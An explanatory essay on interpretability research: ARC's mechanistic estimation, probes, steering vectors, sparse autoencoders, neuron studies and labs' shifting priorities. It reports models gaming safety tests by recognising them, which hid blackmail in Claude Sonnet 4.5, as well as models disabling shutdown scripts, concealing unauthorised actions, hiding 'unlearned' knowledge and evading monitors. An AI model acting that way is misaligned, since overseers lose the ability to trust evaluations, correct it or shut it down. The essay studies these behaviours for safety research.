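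The trained weights are slightly different. Let Δ be the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0, so the network is right when Δ has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. The network only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, so Δ is linear within each of six wedges that meet at the origin. When x₀ is positive, the numbers in k are max(0, x₁ − a·x₀) and max(0, c·x₀ − x₁), where a is at most 1 and c is at least 1. Δ is Q times the second minus P times the first, where P and Q are positive. This gives three of the wedges:

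| Wedge (for positive x₀) | Δ | Can the network be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ above c·x₀ | −P(x₁ − a·x₀) | No, Δ is negative and x₁ is larger |
| x₁ between a·x₀ and c·x₀ | (aP + cQ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ | Yes, close to the line x₀ = x₁ |
| x₁ below a·x₀ | Q(c·x₀ − x₁) | No, Δ is positive and x₀ is larger |

The three wedges for negative x₀ work the same way, so errors are possible only in the two wedges that contain the line x₀ = x₁. In the middle row of the table, the network changes its answer where x₁/x₀ equals (aP + cQ)/(P + Q). This ratio should be exactly 1, but in the trained network it is off by about one part in 2,048, which tilts the line where the answer changes by about 1/4,096 of a radian. All directions from the origin are equally likely, so the error rate is the share of a full circle taken up by two slivers of that angle, 2/4,096 divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000.

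The measured error rate is very close to this value. The deduction took only a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for similar precision.

### Surprise accounting

An accurate estimate could still come from a poor explanation, such as one that lists what the network does in every case. ARC uses surprise accounting to tell whether it has fully understood a network. This method adds up how surprising each fact in the explanation is, then adds any surprise that remains about the network's actual accuracy. The unit is the bit, the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss.

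For the ten-parameter network, ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights in B was larger than 1 in absolute value. These checks accounted for 14 bits. Checking which coefficient of Δ was larger in each of the four outer wedges added 4 bits. In each of the other two wedges, the coefficients matched to one part in 2^11, which added 11 bits. The total is about 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over.

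A full explanation should contain no more surprise than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing the weights. ARC considers 40 bits plausible for this network but didn't measure the optimisation directly, so the comparison is loose. This limit is more useful for ruling out bad explanations, such as checking every linear region of a deep network. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so that explanation would contain far more surprise than the weights could account for.

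### Larger networks in AlgZoo

The next network ARC studied has 32 parameters and finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, and think they more or less understand the network. They also used what they learned to hand-build a version that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

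ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters that picks the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. One of its 16 neurons approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds that. Some others help to compute the largest number when one input is left out, which gives the second-largest when the input left out is the largest. ARC built a network with 22 neurons that uses this method and is 99 per cent accurate, but could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own version. Eleven of the 16 neurons are mostly densely connected, and small errors in the approximations add up. By ARC's standard the account is incomplete, because it doesn't give an estimate of the network's accuracy that can compete with sampling.

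This standard is demanding. Researchers understood the modular addition circuit in a much larger network well enough to replace most of the network's neurons with formulas, yet ARC can't calculate the error rate of a network with 432 parameters. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a method that fails on AlgZoo's networks is unlikely to fully explain a language model.

In the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, wrote that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone. A commenter then described a private tool that had supposedly calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly. According to an AI-written summary, the calculated accuracy was 0.953019, identical to the sampled one. This is a reason for doubt, because an accuracy measured on a million samples would typically be off by about 0.0002, and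 an independent calculation would be very unlikely to match it to six decimal places. The tool may have only sorted the errors in those samples by cause, which would describe the sample without deducing the error rate.

### Rare outputs in small language models

ARC had already tried to estimate the probability of rare events in language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers. They generated inputs by choosing each token independently, picked a target token, and asked how often the model would rank it first. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, with about 4.3 billion runs. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be likely to find a single case.

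Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. Each hit counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's original probability and q(x) its new one. Suppose a model fails only when a particular token appears, which happens once in a million inputs. If testers include the token in a tenth of inputs, 1,000 runs will produce about 100 failures. Each counts as 1/100,000, so averaging over all 1,000 runs gives an estimated rate of one in a million. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that made the rare output more likely.

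They also tried extrapolating from activations. The best of these methods split each set of final-layer activations into two uncorrelated parts and treated the parts as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The resulting estimates were second best overall, behind importance sampling and ahead of naive sampling. Like the forecasts from Jones and colleagues' worst queries, this method still extrapolates from samples, so it isn't fully mechanistic in ARC's later sense.

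Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, and for safety this weakness matters more than its lead in this experiment. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies and infer that it was being tested. If they randomised details such as the president's name, some of the articles might be convincing, but perhaps too few to find by sampling. A method that used the model's internals might detect that certain neurons would trigger the bad behaviour if they all fired together, even if nobody had found an article that made them do so.

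Cryptographic hash functions are a clearer case. They scramble their input so that finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function as random. Wu and Hilton's experiments don't show that language models have outputs whose inputs are this hard to find. The experiments also covered only single-token outputs, which a developer could easily filter, whereas the failures that worry people usually involve long answers or actions.

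### Wide random networks

ARC's strongest result so far is for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The weights were random but known, and the inputs were drawn from a normal distribution. The researchers aimed to estimate a particular network's average output over those inputs.

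Their method tracks the distribution of activations through the network layer by layer, representing it by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The method calculates exactly how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants, but uses an approximate formula for the step that sets negative numbers to zero. For example, if the input to a neuron follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the neuron's average output is about 0.40. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but usually gives a more accurate answer in a wide network.

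For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is around 1/n or smaller. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method is often slower than sampling in actual running time, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise the code.

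The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take. For probabilities around one in 570,000, the error was under 30 per cent of the true value. That many samples would almost always include no output above the threshold.

Random sampling is a fairly weak baseline, though, and a method can beat it without deducing anything from the weights. A contest run by ARC and AIcrowd, a machine-learning competition platform, allowed any method of estimating the outputs of random networks. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that ran each network on a fixed set of carefully chosen inputs. On networks with 32 hidden layers and a width of 256, its score, which combines error and compute, was 4.2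 times better than random sampling's.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of cumulant methods depends on depth divided by width, so these methods should do better when networks are wide relative to their depth. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final networks have a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16, the same depth-to-width ratio as in the four-layer experiments. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo reports ranking about tenth in that phase with a third-order cumulant method.

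### From random networks to language models

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the research programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts out random. The inductive step, which is much harder, is to update the estimate each time training changes the weights.

Training makes this difficult because it can create important relationships among specific groups of neurons. Suppose three neurons are each active half the time, and any two of them are independent. If all three are independent, they will be active together an eighth of the time. But if the third is active only when exactly one of the others is, all three will never be active together. The averages and covariances are the same either way, so a method that tracks only those can't distinguish the two cases. Tracking every group soon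 takes a lot of computation, since a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million groups of three and 175 million groups of four. ARC hopes the explanation could specify which groups matter, but it doesn't yet have a general way to find them.

Another obstacle is that the random-network method starts from an exact formula for the distribution of inputs, and no such formula exists for what people will ask a chatbot. ARC accepts that researchers will have to learn this distribution from samples. It argues that this is safe because training may have shaped a model's parameters to fool its developers, while nothing has shaped the world's data that way. This argument is reasonable for ordinary users but less so for attackers, who choose their prompts to exploit the model.

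The long-term plan is to train models so that the estimated probability of a catastrophe falls, including for catastrophes that never occurred in training. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. For safety use, the estimates would also have to stay accurate while models are trained to reduce them. Otherwise, training could exploit errors in the estimates, as language models exploit flaws in a reward model.

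### Objections and odds

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined several obstacles to the programme in a sequence of posts that ARC lists alongside its own work. ARC's 2026 update says the sequence predates much of the current agenda, but acknowledges that large gaps remain. ARC's researchers don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate. The update says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". The researchers have also spent little time on how to define the behaviour they want.

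A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that this last problem is fundamental because whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on the person, the context and the consequences, so analysing the model alone can't settle it. Christiano partly addresses this in a reply to another commenter about chess programs. If a program stopped trying to win, an estimator wouldn't identify that change, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall. Similarly, developers could estimate the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong. This avoids having to define good intentions, but it would miss harm that investigators couldn't recognise, and Christiano agrees that it is far from foolproof.

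Christiano describes the programme as two bets. One is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

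## Reading the internals of large models

Researchers who study commercial language models have to accept partial explanations instead of the complete ones ARC wants. They look for something inside the model that they can recognise and change, such as a sign that it has detected a test, and leave most of the network unexplained.

### Probes and steering vectors

Most of these methods assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations. At each position, a transformer has a list of several thousand activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A direction v is a list of the same length. Researchers measure how strongly the activations h point in that direction with the dot product v·h, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products.

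A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in this way. To build one for harmful requests, researchers run the model on requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations, and fit the weights w and the constant b in

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

so that p is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for the others. Probes are very cheap to run, because the model has already computed h. But a probe can latch on to any difference between the two sets of examples. If the harmful requests happen to be longer, it may end up detecting length. A model can also carry information that it never uses, so a successful probe doesn't show that the concept affects the answer.

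Steering tests whether a model uses its internal representation of a concept. Researchers usually average the model's activations on prompts that involve the concept, then subtract the average on a contrasting set to get a vector v. While the model is answering, they replace its activation h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (3, 1) on obvious tests and (1, 1) on ordinary requests. The difference, v, is (2, 0). On a new test with activations (2.8, 0.5), subtracting v gives (0.8, 0.5). The first number is now close to its average on ordinary requests, and the second hasn't changed. If the model's answer also changes, the direction affects its behaviour. Real directions rarely isolate a single property, because v includes every average difference between the two sets of prompts. When Anthropic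 steered Claude 3 Sonnet with directions related to social bias and politics, it also ran MMLU and a set of medical questions to measure the effect on the model's general abilities.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A probe or steering vector finds only what someone has decided to look for, while a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too confusing to read. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a simple case of superposition in which two neurons represent five concepts. For example, activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", and activations of 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". Neither neuron has a meaning by itself, and two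 concepts active at once can look like a third.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It computes

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where f is a list of feature strengths, usually much longer than h, and ĥ is a copy of h rebuilt from those features. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises a bad copy and the second penalises active features, so a typical h is the sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Raising λ leaves fewer active features to read but makes the copy worse. Researchers, or another model, read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and name it. Anthropic located millions of concepts inside Claude Sonnet this way.

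Circuit tracing links features into a chain of steps. Researchers train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, so they can replace the layer. For a single prompt, researchers calculate how much each feature adds to each later one. A feature with a strength of 2 contributes 1.2 to a later feature if the connection between them has a weight of 0.6. If the later feature's total input is 2, the earlier one supplies 60 per cent of it. The largest contributions form a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.

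The graph describes the substitute network, so researchers have to check it by changing the same features in the original network. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to some multiple-choice questions, then tested their explanation by steering one feature. Each graph covers only one prompt, and the model may answer a similar prompt in a different way.

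### DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call the way they measured progress a significant mistake. They had scored each autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful.

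They learned more by trying sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier using a few readable features would do better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Results were also poor for unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving this work lower priority. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, however, sparse autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, although they did worse on the English-only data.

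An ordinary probe has a built-in advantage on such tasks because it can use any direction that separates the labelled examples, whereas a classifier built on an autoencoder can use only the features the autoencoder found. The DeepMind team reports that the error in the autoencoder's copy shows no sign of disappearing, and that larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left out. So the error contains information that the model may well be using.

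Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what to look for. In one project, they revealed features that distinguish people and things the model can recall facts about from those it can't. Steering with these features made a model invent answers instead of responding that it didn't know, or respond that it didn't know when the question was simple. The team concluded that the method is good for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for should build a labelled dataset.

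### A second look at single neurons

In November 2026, researchers at two companies argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who worked on some of the original studies, recalls that a 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons. Cammarata now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90 per cent have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. (These figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.)

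Cammarata blames the earlier confusion on flaws in network design and weak tools. Many odd combinations also make sense once one sees how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes.

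Part of the improvement comes from looking at what a neuron does as well as what activates it. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so it works like a steering vector that switches on in certain contexts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The two subjects have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely.

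Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate a neuron's output into words. It estimates how a small change at a middle layer would affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and describe a version that mostly discards them. With the original lens, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

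This doesn't refute the superposition account of scaling laws. Llama-3.1-8B has about 460,000 neurons, which all add to the same 4,096 activations at each position, so their output directions have to overlap and interfere even if every neuron has a single clear function.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's performance depends on the part that can be read. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero each time the model ran, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They call this effect modest, but it may not be, since a similar gap in predicted loss separated Chinchilla from Gopher, and Chinchilla did clearly better on MMLU. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but the weak activations clearly contribute something, and their contribution could matter a great deal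 on a few unusual inputs.

They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. In a fairly easy test, another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder one, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description, and this undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. That is impressive for one neuron, but an explanation of a whole answer would combine thousands of such approximations, and small errors added up even in AlgZoo's 432-parameter network.

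*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons can control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects, though controlling a behaviour doesn't require explaining everything that contributes to it. The paper also finds that circuits built from neurons need no more active units than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, which removes one reason for training the autoencoder.

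### Using neurons for safety

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether readable neurons are useful. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained vectors. Picking neurons this way requires no labelled examples or extra training, so it suits new dangers that nobody has collected examples of yet.

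Studying neurons also helped with auditing, the search for hidden behaviour in a model. Shone and Dunlap examined models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears. They compared each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. Fine-tuning had mostly reused the neurons' existing functions, so descriptions of the original neurons gave clues to the new behaviour. This method requires a copy of the model from before the change, which a developer will have but an outside auditor often won't.

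Their results on unlearning matter most for safety, because developers judge unlearning by test scores. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the work, gives the figures for WMDP-cyber, a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about hacking. Some of the models scored close to 25 per cent when they had to pick A, B, C or D, no better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probability that each model gave to the text of each answer. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning, whereas a model that had forgotten the material would do so on about a quarter.

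Examining the neurons showed how the answers were hidden. In some models, text about hacking set off a change that disrupted later calculations, much like a backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. In other models, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and later layers suppressed it. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. In several models, returning a few dozen of the 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers.

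The problem can be discovered without reading neurons, since comparing answer probabilities requires only the model's outputs. As 新智元 notes, Deeb and Roger had also found signs of it in 2024 without examining the model's internals. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then tested them on other facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy recovered to 88 per cent of its original level. The internal evidence explains why the knowledge comes back and shows how little an attacker might need to change. This is a serious weakness in models whose weights anyone can download. Hiding knowledge works better when a company keeps its weights private, because users can't edit neurons, though they may still find prompts that retrieve the knowledge.

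### A model that recognised its tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. For years researchers discussed it mainly as a theoretical worry. In 2025 Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, and the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them.

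Suppose that a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well on those, and that it misbehaves at a rate m on the rest. The measured rate is then

(1 − r)·m

A result of zero could mean that m is zero, or that r is close to 100 per cent. If r were 99 per cent and m were 8 per cent, the measured rate would be 0.08 per cent, and 300 tests would have a 79 per cent chance of showing no misbehaviour. Running more tests of the same kind would measure that rate more precisely but wouldn't separate m from r. The model's behaviour in those tests was therefore poor evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

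Writing more realistic tests lowers r, but this is hard to keep up because a capable model can recognise text written by another language model, which rules out most easy ways of making tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic instead built a steering vector for evaluation awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations while the model took the same tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent.

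The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders didn't produce a better one, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions. The team needed only a direction that weakened Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested and left enough of the model intact for the test results to be informative. They could do this without knowing how the model recognized a test or how that recognition led to good behavior.

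The project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Finding the right vector took some experimenting. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't make it resort to blackmail in the scenarios that allowed it. A tester who judged these vectors only by what the model said would have thought they worked.

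The scenarios were artificial, so the figure of 8 per cent does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave with real users. Even for the tests themselves, it could be too low, because steering only partly solved the problem. If the model still recognised half of the tests and misbehaved in none of those, its rate on the others would be 16 per cent. The figure could also be too high. If the vector contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it would have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened here but considers it important to check. The experiment does show that the original rate of zero was not a good reason for confidence.

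### Turning activations into text

A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to detect such cases by training two copies of a model together. The first copy turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. Training adjusts both copies to bring the rebuilt activations closer to the originals.

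They report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the second copy always guesses the average activations and 1 if it rebuilds them perfectly. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the typical error is still √0.3, or about 55 per cent, of the activations' typical distance from the average, so the text leaves out a lot. It also contains invented details. For example, the description of a passage about a historical dynasty might mention a king who doesn't appear in the passage. The general theme is more reliable than the details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring positions.

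The researchers therefore checked important readings in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 was going to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activations at the end of the previous line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model switched to a suitable new rhyme about half the time.

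In a more practical case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Few interpretability results trace an odd behaviour to a cause that a developer can fix.

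The descriptions also suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no independent record of what a model recognises. But the descriptions suggested such recognition more often in test transcripts than in real conversations, and less often after the team made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were at least partly right. This supports using them to compare sets of tests, but not to declare any single conversation free of evaluation awareness.

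### Whether large models are too complex to explain

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on mechanistic interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The following month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers that attempts to explain models from their smallest parts would probably fail and should get less funding.

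Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should begin with patterns across many neurons, by analogy with how scientists study other complex systems. Meteorologists don't track every molecule of air, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up the contribution of every brain cell. A language model also has a vast number of parts with many weak connections, and it often behaves much the same after researchers remove entire layers. This is a good argument for choosing larger parts, but it doesn't rule out mechanisms. Weather forecasts are mechanistic, and they come from calculating how heat, air and moisture move between regions many miles wide.

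Next, they argue that no explanation could be both complete and short enough to understand. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, developers could replace the model with something far simpler. This argument seems right for a whole model, but it is much weaker for a single behaviour, as the short account of InceptionV1's curve detectors shows. ARC avoids the problem of length by using explanations that nobody has to read.

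Their most important premise for safety is that shortening an explanation means dropping unusual cases, which is where many of the risks are. Much of a model's size exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers. The evidence from large models mostly supports this. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions fit strong activations best and explain much less about weak ones. The DeepMind team likewise thinks that networks have some readable structure behind the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb on which researchers have made little progress. These methods can find a danger that depends on a prominent concept, as evaluation awareness did in Sonnet 4.5, but may miss one that depends on an odd combination of weak signals.

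Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a decade of disappointing results, and judge the returns to be "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning when tested on one set of sentences, but responded to quite different sentences in another set. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla used for one task, but these worked less well when the question's format changed slightly.

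That verdict came before the work on Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers used access to the model's internals to get a safety test working again. But the method that succeeded, a steering vector, is close to the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, which finds and adjusts patterns across many neurons without explaining each one. The neuron studies are harder to reconcile with their view, since some of the smallest parts turned out to be readable and about as good for steering.

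Hendrycks and Hiscott observe that an MRI scan of a brain shows which regions are active but can't trace a thought from cell to cell. By that standard, probes and text descriptions of activations are already crude scans, and Amodei's hope looks more realistic than if it required complete reverse-engineering. Such scans can't yet show that a model is aligned. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who is optimistic about using interpretability to "demonstrate misalignment" but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

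### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it was moving from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, researchers should start from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests. They then choose a task on today's models to measure their progress towards that goal, and try the simplest methods first.

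The team had two main reasons. Models had started to show behaviour worth studying, including evaluation awareness and reward hacking, so researchers no longer had to guess what future problems would look like. The team was also disappointed with the progress of ambitious work. Besides the errors in sparse autoencoders, it points to self-repair, in which disabling one part of a network causes other parts to compensate, so the results are hard to interpret. Models that reason at length and use tools are also harder to trace than models that predict a single word.

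Simple methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning and changing its prompt, can be enough to explain its behaviour without examining its activations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that it would be shut down before finishing a set of maths problems, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, rather than trying to preserve itself. When researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation didn't hold for every model, since Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction.

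Choosing a task also creates a risk of overfitting to it. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions would do very well on a test made of such admissions but miss real deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without helping with the real goal.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that they might have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Ngo saw pragmatic interpretability as part of a wider retreat, in which much of AI safety had stopped trying to understand intelligence and worked on small reductions in risk instead. He later edited the comment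 to add that the DeepMind programme was more principled than his other examples and not his main target.

One commenter replied that most progress comes from small steps, and that many people sincerely expect such steps to reduce the danger substantially. Another pointed out that open-ended curiosity also drove the development of AI, so it isn't automatically good for safety. The DeepMind team concedes that, in a technical sense, it has given up on complete reverse-engineering. It wants some researchers to continue with basic science, though its members disagree about how many, and it thinks the field already has more of this work than its value justifies. It advises researchers exploring a new idea to stop after about two weeks and check whether they can use the idea to predict anything.

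Newton and Darwin are weak evidence by themselves, because we remember the curious people who succeeded. The neuron studies are a better test. They started with the sort of basic question that Ngo wants people to ask, whether single neurons mean anything, which most of the field considered settled. A planner looking for the quickest way to improve safety in 2025 would probably have ignored it. Yet practical tests of the kind the DeepMind team asks for, such as whether neurons could detect harmful text, helped make the answer convincing. Cammarata spent many months on this kind of work, so a two-week limit would be too short for it, but a requirement to end with a prediction would not have ruled it out.

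### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long been the main group pursuing the ambitious programme. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team too had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that models don't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic science, including research on how models generalise from their training.

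One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may stop being a reliable way to oversee it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful methods could become less effective as AI develops. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If DeepMind's researchers had met the shutdown problem in a model that wrote down little of its reasoning, they might have learned nothing from the simple method they used.

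The other pressure comes from real incidents in which Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions that their instructions didn't allow. Investigators want to know what a model was responding to when it acted, and its later account may not be accurate. Present methods suit this kind of investigation fairly well because it starts from a known event, so researchers can form a few hypotheses and test each one by steering the model or changing the prompt.

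Continuous monitoring is harder, because a monitor has to catch misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet. A probe needs labelled examples, which are scarce for reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's output, and text descriptions of activations contain fabricated details. Even with a monitor that works, developers will have to be careful. If they train a model until the monitor stops raising alarms, the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing to misbehave, much as the models in Gao and colleagues' experiments learned to score higher on a reward model without giving better answers.

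## Emergent misalignment, a failure found first and explained later

In emergent misalignment, training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly at unrelated ones. Monitors work best when developers know what to look for, and hardly anyone was looking for this when researchers came across it in 2025 while testing a model's answers. Others then measured when it happens, and within months teams had found directions in the activations that control it.

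### Insecure code and harmful answers

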